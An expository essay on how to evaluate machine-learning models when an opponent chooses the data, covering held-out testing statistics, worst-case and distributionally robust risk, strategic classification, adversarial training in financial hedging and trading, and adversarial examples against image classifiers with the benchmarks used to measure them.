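# Robustness against an adversary: what a test should measure when an opponent chooses the data

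## What a held-out test measures and what it assumes

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps working when the data it receives differ from the data used to design and test it. The difference can be accidental, as when customers' habits change, or deliberate, as when a spammer rewords a message to get it past a filter or a trader who has guessed a rival's strategy buys just ahead of it. Computer scientists, statisticians and economists have all studied deliberate interference, but they define robustness in conflicting ways. Most of their definitions modify the same standard procedure, the held-out test.

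### Risk and the average that estimates it

A model here is a rule that takes an input, such as the text of an email, and returns a prediction, such as "spam". Its builders adjust it until its predictions fit the training data, which are past inputs paired with the right answers. A model can memorise its training data, so a good fit is little evidence that it will predict well on new inputs. The builders therefore keep some examples out of training, called the held-out set, and score the finished model on those. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, trace what may be the first such split to Woody Bledsoe, who used a Bell Labs collection of characters handwritten by 50 people. He fitted a program to the characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, where it got about 60% wrong.

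To score a model, a tester needs a loss function, which puts a number on each mistake. The simplest gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate. Risk is the model's expected loss on a stated distribution. For a model f, an input X and its right answer Y,

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)],

where E stands for the average over every case the distribution could produce, each weighted by its probability. Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody holds the whole distribution. The tester holds n examples and can average the loss over those.

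That average is a sound estimate of the risk when the test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution. If that distribution is the one in the definition of R(f), each example's expected loss is R(f), so the average is an unbiased estimate of R(f). Because the draws are independent, lucky and unlucky ones tend to cancel, and the variance of the average is the variance of a single loss divided by n. The builders must also finish the model before anyone looks at the held-out set.

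Hardt and Recht illustrate an i.i.d. sample with a procedure that repeatedly picks a voter uniformly at random from all eligible voters in the United States. They then ask the reader to imagine a random sample of spoken English sentences, for which the procedure is much less clear.

### An error rate of 5% on 10,000 examples

Suppose a spam filter gets 500 of 10,000 held-out emails wrong, an error rate p of 5%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of such a score, roughly its typical distance from the true error rate, as √(p(1 − p)/n). For this filter, that is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or 0.22 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 0.43 points either way, so the interval runs from 4.57% to 5.43%. If the tester repeated the test many times with fresh emails, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the filter's true error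 rate.

The 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples, but 10,000 is well above that. A more cautious tester could use Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume a bell curve but does require losses to have a known maximum. It gives a margin of 1.36 points for the same test.

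Both margins are too narrow if the emails are not independent. Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the naive one on a reading-comprehension test in which several questions share one passage. Spam comes in campaigns, so the filter's test could easily have a similar problem, and a factor of three would widen 0.43 points to about 1.3.

Reusing the held-out set does more damage. Hardt and Recht show how badly repeated testing can mislead with the example of an analyst who writes 1,000 classifiers that label each email by coin flip, keeps those that beat 50% on the held-out set, and takes a majority vote of their labels. By a rough calculation, with 10,000 test emails the vote would get only about 43% of them wrong, because the classifiers were selected on those same emails, but its error on new mail would still be 50%.

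Losses measured in money pose a further problem because they have no ceiling at 1. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, repeatedly drew 2,000 Californian census block groups at random and fitted two models of house values to them, a linear formula and a decision tree. They compared the models by cross-validation, a variant of the held-out test in which every example takes a turn as the test case. Over the whole state, the linear formula's typical error was around $200,000 and the tree's was $74,000. Cross-validation nonetheless favored the worse model in about 75% of 50,000 repetitions, even though its estimates were almost exactly right on average. Both results are possible only if a few samples produced enormous errors and most gave no sign of them. A trading strategy that earns a little most weeks and occasionally loses a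 fortune would produce the same pattern.

The 0.43 points cover only sampling error, the gap between score and risk that comes from drawing test examples at random. If next month's mail comes from a different source, the filter could get 30% of it wrong even though the tester's arithmetic was correct. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) explains both the guarantee and its condition. The guarantee holds for any model, training method and training set, which is why practitioners rely on it so heavily. But it requires test examples from the true target distribution, and no calculation on the test set can establish that they came from there.

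### Three ways the assumption fails

Data can change for reasons unrelated to the model. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, started as two batches, with training digits from US Census Bureau employees and test digits from high-school students. According to Hardt and Recht, its makers shuffled the batches together and split them again, which made the training and test data match. A firm that had trained its software on the employees' digits and then had to read the students' could not have done the same, because it doesn't control whose handwriting it receives. But it could collect recent examples, test on those, and expect the result to hold for about as long as the handwriting stays the same.

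An opponent who picks the data can change it in response to the classifier. Once spammers learn what a filter looks for, they break up the telltale words with punctuation and pad their messages with innocent ones. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out in *Adversarial Classification* that methods built for drift let the source of the data change over time, but do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself". Fresh data then help less than one would hope, because they record how spammers responded to the old filter, and spammers will change their messages again in response to a new one.

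An opponent may cause a model to make errors without wanting it to fail. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) describes loan applicants who raise their credit scores, and so their chance of a loan, without becoming better qualified. Some of them would have repaid anyway. The applicants want the loan, and any error the lender makes is a by-product.

Using a model can change the data even without an opponent. A trading rule that buys whenever it predicts a rise pushes up the price it was predicting. Lee and Zrnic (2026) point out in *Partially Performative Prediction* that disease forecasts can work in the opposite direction, by guiding measures that slow the spread. Researchers describe this link with a distribution map, a function from the deployed model to the data that result. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) explains the consequence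 for testing, which is that deployment changes the distribution the model will face, so the training data are no longer an i.i.d. sample from it.

One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the data would have changed in the same way if nobody had deployed the model. If so, the change is drift. If not, it may be an ordinary side effect of deployment, or somebody may be choosing inputs with a goal in mind. The difference matters because a person with a goal will look for weak spots. Real systems rarely fit just one case. Lee and Zrnic treat each period's data as a weighted mixture of one part that responds to the model and another that changes for outside reasons. The data behind a loan score in a recession has both parts, and also includes some applicants who are gaming the score.

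### Players, payoffs and moves

When someone chooses the data on purpose, the natural way to describe the problem is with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The players here are the model's builder and whoever supplies the inputs. Each player has payoffs, numbers that measure how good each outcome is for that player. A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what the other player has done.

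An opponent's payoffs should include what it loses by altering the data. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, a spammer gains utility when a message gets through and loses some with each alteration. The spammer's best response is to find the disguise that works with the smallest loss, and to use it only if that loss is less than the gain. A spammer will not edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything. This limits what a test has to cover, since many possible disguises are not worth using.

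It also matters who moves first. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), the learner trains a classifier, and the adversary observes what the classifier can do before generating new data. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before replying. A held-out test doesn't account for this order, because its examples were all fixed before the learner trained the classifier.

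What each player knows is harder to specify. Dalvi and colleagues assume that both sides know all of each other's costs and payoffs, but concede that this is unlikely in practice. Lenders often keep their scoring formulas secret to deny applicants this knowledge. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues consider secrecy a weak defence because formulas leak and outsiders can often infer much about them from who gets accepted.

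A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Assuming a zero-sum game is convenient because the builder can then prepare for an opponent who only wants to maximize the builder's loss. Hardt and colleagues object that this assumption rarely fits decisions about people, where both sides can do well, as when a good student gets into a good college. They count the 2004 spam work by Dalvi and colleagues among the zero-sum models, which seems a little unfair, because Dalvi and colleagues give the two players separate payoffs and costs that need not cancel.

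### The vocabulary of trading

Financial markets supply the hardest examples. A return is the gain or loss on an investment as a fraction of the money put in. A share that rises from $50.00 to $50.40 has returned 0.8%, or 80 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If other investments of the same risk returned 0.5% over that period, the remaining 30 basis points are excess return, which traders call alpha: the part of the return that the risk taken does not explain.

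Average returns alone make reckless strategies look better than they are, so investors also look at the Sharpe ratio. This is the average excess return, meaning the return above the risk-free rate (what a safe government bond pays), divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. If a strategy averages 9% a year when safe bonds pay 4%, and its excess return has a standard deviation of 10%, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5. The ratio has sampling error because it is estimated from a finite record.

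Trades on most exchanges go through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell with their prices and quantities. The best offer to buy might be $49.99 and the best offer to sell $50.01. Often both come from a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy or sell and earns the gap between its two prices, as long as the people it trades with don't know something it doesn't. Here the gap is two cents on fifty dollars, or four basis points, which can be enough to decide whether a strategy works. Even if a strategy correctly predicts a rise of three basis points, buying at $50.01 and selling at the new best offer to buy will lose about half a cent a share.

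A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past market data. It is the trader's version of a held-out test, and careful traders reserve some years of prices for it. But the recorded prices come from a market in which the strategy was not trading, so they don't reflect its price impact, which is the change in price its own orders would have caused, or how other traders would have reacted to those orders.

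### Choosing what to estimate

The evaluation target is the quantity a test is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, shows how easily this target goes unstated even when no adversary is involved. The percentage of questions that a language model gets right might stand for its accuracy on exactly those questions or on the wider population of similar ones. The margin of error is larger for the wider population, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed list of questions without differing significantly on the population.

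Binette and Reiter, borrowing from clinical trials, want evaluators to define what they are estimating before they choose how to estimate it. The evaluator has to specify the measure, the population it applies to, how to acquire the data (including what to do about missing or doubtful cases) and how to combine the results into one figure. In an ordinary held-out test, evaluators tend to think least about the population, because the data seem to define it already.

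A trading rule might have a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 in a ten-year backtest. If the target is the rule's performance on those ten years of recorded prices, the backtest has already measured it. But an investor presumably cares about next year, when the rule's orders will be in the market, rivals may copy them and somebody may place misleading ones. The target could then be the expected return after everyone has responded, the worst expected return over a stated set of distributions (an uncertainty set), or the shortfall against the best fixed rule in hindsight. A single rule can look excellent by one of these measures and ruinous by another, so the test's designer has to decide which one to estimate.

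## Robustness as performance in the worst case

One way to allow for an opponent who picks the data is to score a model on several distributions instead of one, and keep the worst score. The tester writes down an uncertainty set U, the set of distributions that might supply the future data, and computes

worst-case risk of f = max over P in U of R_P(f),

where R_P(f) is the model's risk on P. By this standard a robust model is one with a low worst-case risk. If U contains a single distribution, the formula gives ordinary risk again.

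### A game against nature

The idea comes from statistics and originally didn't involve hostile opponents. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered an experimenter who must choose a decision rule without knowing which distribution produces the observations. Each rule's risk depends on the true distribution, and usually no rule has the lowest risk for every distribution. An experimenter who knew how probable each distribution was could choose the rule with the lowest average risk, which Wald called a Bayes solution. He thought that experimenters seldom know these probabilities, and for those who don't, he suggested the minimax solution, the rule whose largest risk is as small as possible.

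Wald saw that this has the form of a zero-sum game. Nature picks the distribution, the experimenter picks the rule, and the risk is the experimenter's loss and Nature's gain. He admitted that the analogy is imperfect because "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk. But since the experimenter doesn't know what Nature has picked, Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature did wish to maximize it.

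### How to build the set

The modern version is distributionally robust optimization, which looks for the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's set contains every distribution with that mean and variance. This set is often too large, because very different distributions can share a mean and variance, and a seller with good records could rule some of them out.

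The alternative is to include every distribution within some distance of the observed data, so that the set is a ball centred on the data. One kind of distance allows only reweighting. In an ordinary test, each of the N examples has weight 1/N. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) gives the general form, in which an adversary may choose other weights ω_j that add up to 1, as long as the average of φ(Nω_j) is at most θ. The function φ is convex and equals zero when a weight is unchanged, and θ sets the size of the ball.

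The spam filter that got 500 of 10,000 emails wrong has an error rate of p = 0.05. With φ(t) = (t − 1)², the adversary moves weight onto the 500 errors until it reaches the limit θ, and the worst-case error rate is p + √(θp(1 − p)). That is 7.2% for θ = 0.01 and 11.9% for θ = 0.1. For θ = 0.00038 it is 5.43%, the top of the 95% interval for the same test, so a ball that small accounts only for sampling error.

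With a Wasserstein ball, the adversary can move the examples themselves, subject to a limit on how far they move on average. It can therefore produce an email that nobody has seen before, which reweighting can't do. This suits price data, because shifting prices by a few cents gives a history that never happened but easily might have.

If the data come from known groups, the set can contain every mixture of those groups. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the highest group risk. The worst-case risk is therefore the model's error rate on its worst group.

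### A ranking that flips at one in seven

Suppose a firm receives two kinds of spam: advertisements, which are common, and forged invoices, which are rare. Filter A errs on 5% of the advertisements and 40% of the invoices. Filter B errs on 10% of each. If s is the share of spam that is invoices, A's risk is 5% + 35% × s, and B's is 10% for any s.

Last year 5% of the spam was invoices. On that mix, A's error rate is 6.75% and B's is 10%, so A does better on an ordinary held-out test. A spammer who controls the mix and knows that the firm uses A will send only invoices, which will raise A's error rate to 40%, while B's would still be 10%. The two filters have the same error rate when the invoice share s is 1/7, or about 14%.

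The worst-case standard can also favour A. If the firm had good reason to think that invoices would never exceed 10% of its spam, A's worst case would be 8.5%, and A would be better by both standards.

The worst-group figure is also harder to measure precisely. With 10,000 held-out messages, only 500 would be invoices, so the 95% margin of error on A's 40% would be 4.3 points either way, compared with about half a point on its overall 6.75%.

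### An opponent who sees the coin

Now suppose the firm has two detectors. One misses 10% of forged invoices and 50% of fake password notices, and the other misses 50% of the invoices and 10% of the notices. If the firm uses only one detector, an opponent who knows which one it is will send the kind of message it misses more often, and half of those messages will get through.

The firm can do better by flipping a fair coin to choose the detector for each message and keeping the result secret. Whichever kind of message the opponent sends, each detector checks it half the time, so the miss rate is (10% + 50%)/2 = 30%. But if the opponent can see how the coin landed before choosing what to send, the miss rate returns to 50%. If the opponent has to commit first and the firm can see the choice, the firm picks the right detector and misses only 10%.

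With the same detectors and the same set of possible attacks, the miss rate has ranged from 10% to 50% depending only on the order of moves and what each side can see. An uncertainty set alone therefore doesn't determine how robust a system is. The 30% case is Wald's game, in which each player chooses without knowing the other's choice and the experimenter may randomize. The formula for worst-case risk, applied to one fixed model, describes an opponent who moves second and knows the model.

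If the firm flips the coin once and uses the result for a month, a spammer can learn the result by sending a few messages of each kind and seeing which ones arrive. Flipping the coin again for every message prevents this, because past results don't help to predict the next one.

### Imagined adversaries

Many adversaries in this literature are hypothetical and represent what the modeller doesn't know, as Nature did in Wald's work. Two recent studies in finance show how such adversaries can be useful.

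A bank that has sold an option, a contract whose payout depends on a share's future price, can offset the risk by trading the share. In deep hedging, a neural network trained on simulated prices decides how much of the share to hold at each date. The simulations never match real markets exactly. In the University of St.Gallen's *New AI method for hedging finance market transactions* (2026), Lukas Gonon, who worked on the first of these studies, points out that they often smooth away jumps and sharp reversals.

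He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, attacked a standard network. An algorithm shifted the simulated price paths, within a Wasserstein ball, in the direction that most increased the network's loss. That loss, an average over the worst outcomes, rose from 1.93 to 2.45 at a radius of 0.1 and to 8.07 at a radius of 0.5. At the smaller radii the attack barely changed the paths' covariances, so a routine statistical check could easily have missed it.

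They then trained networks against the attack. At each step the algorithm found damaging versions of the paths, and the network learned from both these and the originals. They tested the networks on a million new paths from the same simulator. With 5,000 training paths, the adversarially trained networks had a mean loss of 2.86, compared with 6.21 for ordinary ones. The worst adversarially trained network had a loss of 3.60, compared with 10.62 for the worst ordinary network. With plenty of training data, the two methods had nearly equal losses of about 1.95.

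The training and test paths came from the same source, so that result doesn't really show robustness to a changing world. The adversary seems to have kept the networks from overfitting to a small sample. This fits with Kuhn and colleagues' survey, which notes that several standard penalties against overfitting are equivalent to protection against a worst case. However, the advantage persisted when He and colleagues changed the simulator's parameters by up to 10%.

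They also tested on real shares. They fitted the simulations to prices up to 8 March 2020 and began the test the next day, during the pandemic crash. Adversarial training improved the basic strategy for all five companies. When the simulations already covered a range of parameters, it helped for three companies and slightly hurt performance for two. Each result comes from a single price path, so this is weak evidence.

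Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, built a generator that produces artificial market data from 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates. An adversary learns to change the indicators, within a limit, so that a trading program loses money. The program can't observe these changes and has to infer the state of the economy from the market. Each side trains against an average of the other's past strategies, which stabilizes the learning.

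Xia and colleagues tested the program on 2021–2024 prices for nine exchange-traded funds, which follow things like gold, the yen or a share index. It had the highest annual return of all the methods on seven of them. When they replaced the adversary with random noise, the return fell on all nine, for instance from 19.0% to 11.5% on a fund of large technology shares. (For a fund that follows the British pound, the noise version has exactly the same three figures as an unrelated method, which may be a copying error.)

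Training against a cruder adversary, which disturbed the program's inputs directly instead of working through the generator, made the program trade too cautiously. On the gold fund, its value never fell more than 2.8% from a peak, but it earned only 1.4% a year, compared with 4.8% from holding the fund. This suggests that even a simulated adversary needs realistic limits, or the program will learn only to stay out of the market.

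The study is decent evidence that training against an imagined adversary is useful, but it provides little evidence about how a program would perform against a rival who has studied it. The 2022 interest rate rises weren't intended to hurt these programs, and the recorded prices didn't react to their trades. A real adversary can examine a deployed model, look for its weak points and try again after a failure. It also has actual limits, such as its budget and access, whereas the modeller chooses the limits of an imagined adversary.

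### Are the probabilities really unknown?

To prefer filter B based on a set of distributions, the firm has to assume that it can't say how probable each distribution is, that the set contains the right distributions, and that it should then compare the filters by their largest risk across the set.

Bayesians reject the first assumption. They hold that a decision-maker always has some opinion about what is likely and should use it. In the invoice example, the firm needs only its best estimate of the share s, because A's risk rises linearly with s. It should choose A unless that estimate exceeds 1/7. A firm that saw 5% last year and still chooses B is acting as if it expected almost three times that share. Wald proved that, under weak conditions, a minimax rule is also the Bayes solution for some "least favorable" prior, so using one amounts to holding a pessimistic belief about the world,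 even if the user doesn't acknowledge it. Savage set out to justify devices of this kind in the first edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, but in the preface to the second he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" ones (Savage, 1972).

Defenders reply that choosing a filter requires some opinion, because neither filter is better on every mix and the error rates alone can't decide between them. Lecture slides from cemmap, a research centre in London, make the general point that there is no optimal way to choose among such rules, only reasonable ways.

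Kuhn and colleagues also appeal to psychology. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix, even though the unknown mix might favour them. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised this aversion in 1989 with a theory in which people judge each option by the worst of several probability distributions. Rhesus macaques show the same aversion when they gamble for juice. These findings are good evidence that the aversion is common, but not that it is wise.

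There is a better reply when the opponent is real. A spammer who knows that the firm uses filter A will send invoices, so a good forecast is more than one in seven. A Bayesian can agree with this and choose B. The objection therefore has little force when the adversary is real, though it remains serious when the adversary is imagined.

### Who chose the set?

The objection that the set is arbitrary is harder to answer, because the mathematics doesn't determine which cap on the share of invoices is right. A wins if the firm sets the cap at 10%, but at 20% A's worst case is 12% and B wins.

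Kuhn and colleagues have a partial answer for balls around the data. The radius can shrink as data accumulate, and if it shrinks to zero while the data converge on the true distribution, the problem becomes the ordinary one of minimizing risk on that distribution. This works when more data can reduce the uncertainty, but it doesn't help with a spammer, because ten years of old emails put no limit on what arrives next week. They concede that their results are sensitive to the radius. Reporting worst-case risk over a range of radii, as they did when they attacked the standard network, would be more honest than publishing a single number for one radius.

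The shape of the set also matters, and researchers tend to pick shapes that are easy to define. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues checked whether protection against these easily defined changes carries over to changes that nobody designed. They ran 204 models under 213 test conditions. All the models classified images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Some conditions were synthetic, such as blur, artificial fog or pixel changes computed to fool the model. Others were natural, meaning unaltered pictures from a different source, such as ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected to reproduce ImageNet's original test set.

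More accurate models tend to do better on other tests too, so Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on the new pictures exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict. Effective robustness to image corruptions such as blur and fog was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24). The correlation was about zero for resistance to computed attacks (r = −0.05). Training on far more data was the main thing that helped, but at best it only reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

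Protection against designed changes sometimes carries over to natural ones. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues collected ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as paintings, sculptures and the like. When Taori and colleagues analysed it, models trained on synthetic distortions had up to 11.2 points of effective robustness, and one adversarially trained model had 22.7. Whether protection carries over depends on the natural change, so a tester can't assume it will.

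They also tested models on ImageNet-A, a collection containing only photographs that one particular model, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Models weaker than the ResNet-50 did little better than chance. Among stronger models, each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. A fixed set of photographs chosen to fool an old model soon stops being hard for better models, whereas a live opponent would look for new photographs that fool them.

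### Is the largest risk the right thing to compare?

Suppose some spam comes in encrypted attachments, which neither filter can read. A misclassifies 60% of it and B misclassifies 61%. Encrypted spam is now the worst case for both filters, so A has the better worst-case performance by one point, even though B is 30 points better on invoices.

Savage's remedy was to compare regrets. A filter's regret on a given kind of spam is its error rate minus that of the best available filter on that kind, and the minimax regret rule picks the filter whose largest regret is smallest. A's largest regret is 30 points, on invoices, and B's is 5, on advertisements, so the rule picks B. Regret can also be applied to a long run of decisions, where it requires no probability distributions.

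But regret depends on what else is on the menu. Add a dreadful filter C that happens to be good at encrypted spam:

| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on advertisements | 5% | 10% | 90% |
| Error on invoices | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| Error on encrypted spam | 60% | 61% | 20% |
| Largest error | 60% | 61% | 90% |
| Largest regret, choosing between A and B | 30 | 5 | – |
| Largest regret with C available | 40 | 41 | 85 |

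No one would choose C, yet its presence makes A preferable to B. Savage's book discusses this failure to order options consistently in a section of its chapter on objections to minimax rules.

Regret makes most sense when nobody is choosing the spam, because it keeps a case where all the filters do badly from determining which filter ranks best. A spammer who wants to get as much through as possible will send that case, so only A's one-point advantage on it matters.

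Another compromise is to ignore the very worst cases. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, apply random alterations to an image and count the model as failing only if more than a fraction ρ of them fool it. With ρ = 0.01, the model has to withstand 99% of the alterations. Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare alterations cause most of the loss in ordinary accuracy from worst-case training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their method did six percentage points better than its rivals at withstanding 99% of alterations. They also argue that it avoids the extra data that worst-case training can require.

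Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, show that this last advantage does not always hold. They describe the opponent as a "lazy adversary", who picks an alteration at random instead of searching for the worst. Even against this opponent, some very simple families of models contain a perfect member, but no method can reliably pick a good one from the family, however much data it has. The difficulty comes partly from the sharp cut-off at ρ. They prove that ordinary training works with losses that change smoothly as more alterations succeed.

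A lazy adversary is a fair description of accidental changes, such as a smudged lens or poor light, and a tolerance of 1% may be sensible for them. But that tolerance gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If one alteration in a hundred fools the model, an attacker who tries 100 at random has a 63% chance of finding one that works. An attacker who can calculate where the weak spots are may need only one attempt.

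## Adversaries who alter individual inputs

Many models have weak spots that are easy to calculate. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, includes an ordinary neural network that labels 94.78% of its test photographs correctly. Each pixel has colour values from 0 to 255. If an attacker can shift every value by up to 8, a change that people barely notice, the network's accuracy falls to zero. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err.

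### A separate worst case for every example

To score a model against this kind of attacker, a tester would replace each test input with the most damaging version the attacker could have made, and then average the losses. The average estimates the model's adversarial risk:

adversarial risk of f = E[max over x′ in N(X) of loss(f(x′), Y)],

where N(X) is the set of permitted versions of X. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, let N(X) contain the inputs within a distance ε of X, with ε small enough that the right answer stays the same.

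The maximum is inside the expectation because the adversary sees each example and picks a change to suit it. Suppose brightening fools a model on one image and darkening fools it on another. An adversary who must apply the same change to both causes one error, and an adversary who can change each image differently causes two. With the maximum outside the expectation, the formula would describe the weaker adversary.

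Adversarial risk is also the worst-case risk over an uncertainty set U, which contains every distribution that someone could produce by drawing examples from the original distribution and moving each input by at most ε. After such a move, an example's loss is no more than the largest loss within ε of its starting point, so the model's risk on any distribution in U cannot exceed its adversarial risk. The risk reaches that limit when every example moves to the point within ε where its loss is largest.

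This set is smaller than a Wasserstein ball of the same radius, which limits only the average movement. Suppose four images need changes of 2, 5, 9 and 20 levels before a model mislabels them. If the limit is 4 levels per image, the adversary can flip only the first, and the error rate is 25%. If the limit is an average of 4, the adversary can divide 16 levels among the images, exactly enough to flip the first three, and the error rate is 75%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also describes a measure that needs no limit, the average size of the smallest damaging change, which is 9 levels for these images.

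### What a threat model has to state

A threat model specifies what the adversary wants, what it knows, what kinds of changes it can make and how much it can change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits could corrupt the model's stored parameters.

The spammer who sends forged invoices wants to get one into the inbox. This attacker gains nothing when the filter blocks genuine mail, so a test of the filter against it should count only the invoices that get through. Some other attackers want any error, and others want one particular wrong answer.

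An attacker's knowledge can range from a full copy of the model (white-box access) to only the model's answers to the attacker's queries (a common form of black-box access). Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A fresh coin flip for every message meets both conditions, but if the firm flips the coin only once a month, an attacker can work out the result from repeated queries.

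The permitted changes depend on the application. A forger can reword an invoice but has to keep the account number, and a malware author can restructure a program as long as it still does its damage. Someone attacking a trading model can place misleading orders but usually can't edit the exchange's records. The adversary's budget may limit the size of each change, as ε does, or the number of attempts.

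An attack that exceeds the stated limits does not refute the defender's claim, but it may show that the claim has little practical use if real attackers can exceed those limits too.

### Why a failed attack proves little

An ordinary held-out test gives an unbiased estimate of risk, but nothing comparable exists for adversarial risk, because nobody can check every permitted version of an input. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and if each can move by up to 8 levels in either direction, the number of permitted versions has nearly 3,800 digits. Random sampling is no substitute for checking them all. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

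Testers run an attack, which searches for altered versions of an input that the model gets wrong. Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient to calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, then repeatedly alter the image in the direction that increases the loss. Finding such a version proves that the model has a weakness, but a poor search can miss versions that exist. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model would get right whatever permitted change the adversary made. Adding test images reduces the sampling error but does not remove this bias.

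A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a particular input can alter the model's prediction. One method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each pixel may lie anywhere within 8 levels of its recorded value, and from these ranges the method calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer, up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the image is safe. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so the method fails to certify some safe images. The share of images it certifies is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

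RobustBench gives a lower and an upper bound on accuracy under attack for one model from 2020. The model's builders proved that 32.24% of its answers stay correct under any allowed alteration, and 32.64% survived the attacks tried, so only 40 of the 10,000 test images are in doubt. The ordinary sampling margin on such a score is about 0.9 points, so the choice of test images could change the score more than any undiscovered attack could. But the model labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

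### The defences that Uesato and colleagues broke

The upper bound can be very loose. Uesato and colleagues tested several recent defences roughly as their inventors had, then attacked each one with a method suited to it.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | under 10% |
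| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | under 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | just under 47% |

A denoising network that won a competition for defences cleaned each image before passing it to a classifier. Its inventors had tested it by calculating image changes that would fool the classifier alone, then checking whether the images still fooled it after cleaning. Uesato and colleagues attacked the denoiser and classifier as one network and reduced the accuracy to zero.

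PixelDefend adjusts an image in many small steps to make it more typical of the training data. The gradient fades over those steps, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. The weak spots remained, and a search that used only the model's outputs found them. A related detector flagged 99.7% of adversarial images while raising false alarms on 1% of normal ones. When the attack also optimized its images to look typical to the detector, the detector flagged none of them.

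They call the difference between the true adversarial risk and the measured risk "obscurity". For the denoiser it was 75 percentage points, far more than any sampling error.

Adversarial training, in which the model learns from training images altered to make it err, held up. Only 0.2% of images withstood the gradient attack but not the search that didn't rely on gradients. Later attacks have not defeated the method either. The original model, published by Aleksander Madry and colleagues in 2018, still has 44.04% robust accuracy on RobustBench.

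### The standard attacks become a held-out set

RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed group of four attacks. Its best CIFAR-10 model gets 93.68% of unaltered images right and 73.71% under attack, so small changes can still turn a right answer into a wrong one on about a fifth of the images. *RobustBench*'s documentation, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists best scores under attack of 42.66% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred categories, and 59.68% on ImageNet, where the limit on changes is halved to 4 levels.

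*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks a 2024 model first on CIFAR-10. Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found the robust models 7.9 points less accurate on these images, on average.

Builders know the four attacks in advance and can keep whichever design scores best against them, which is the same problem as reusing a held-out set. Attacks add a danger that held-out photographs don't, because each attack is a search for weak spots. A new design can disrupt that search without removing the weak spots, even if the builder didn't intend it to.

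MeanSparse, an add-on for networks that have already had adversarial training, seems to be an example. On the leading CIFAR-10 model, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but under an attack adapted to the add-on, accuracy was 73.10%, slightly lower than without it. Similarly, on RobustBench's leading CIFAR-100 model, the add-on raised accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, and an adapted attack cut it to 42.25%. An unrelated CIFAR-10 model from 2021 fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%. Which version ranks as the most robust depends on which score is used, and Bunzel, using the AutoAttack scores, names the version with the add-on.

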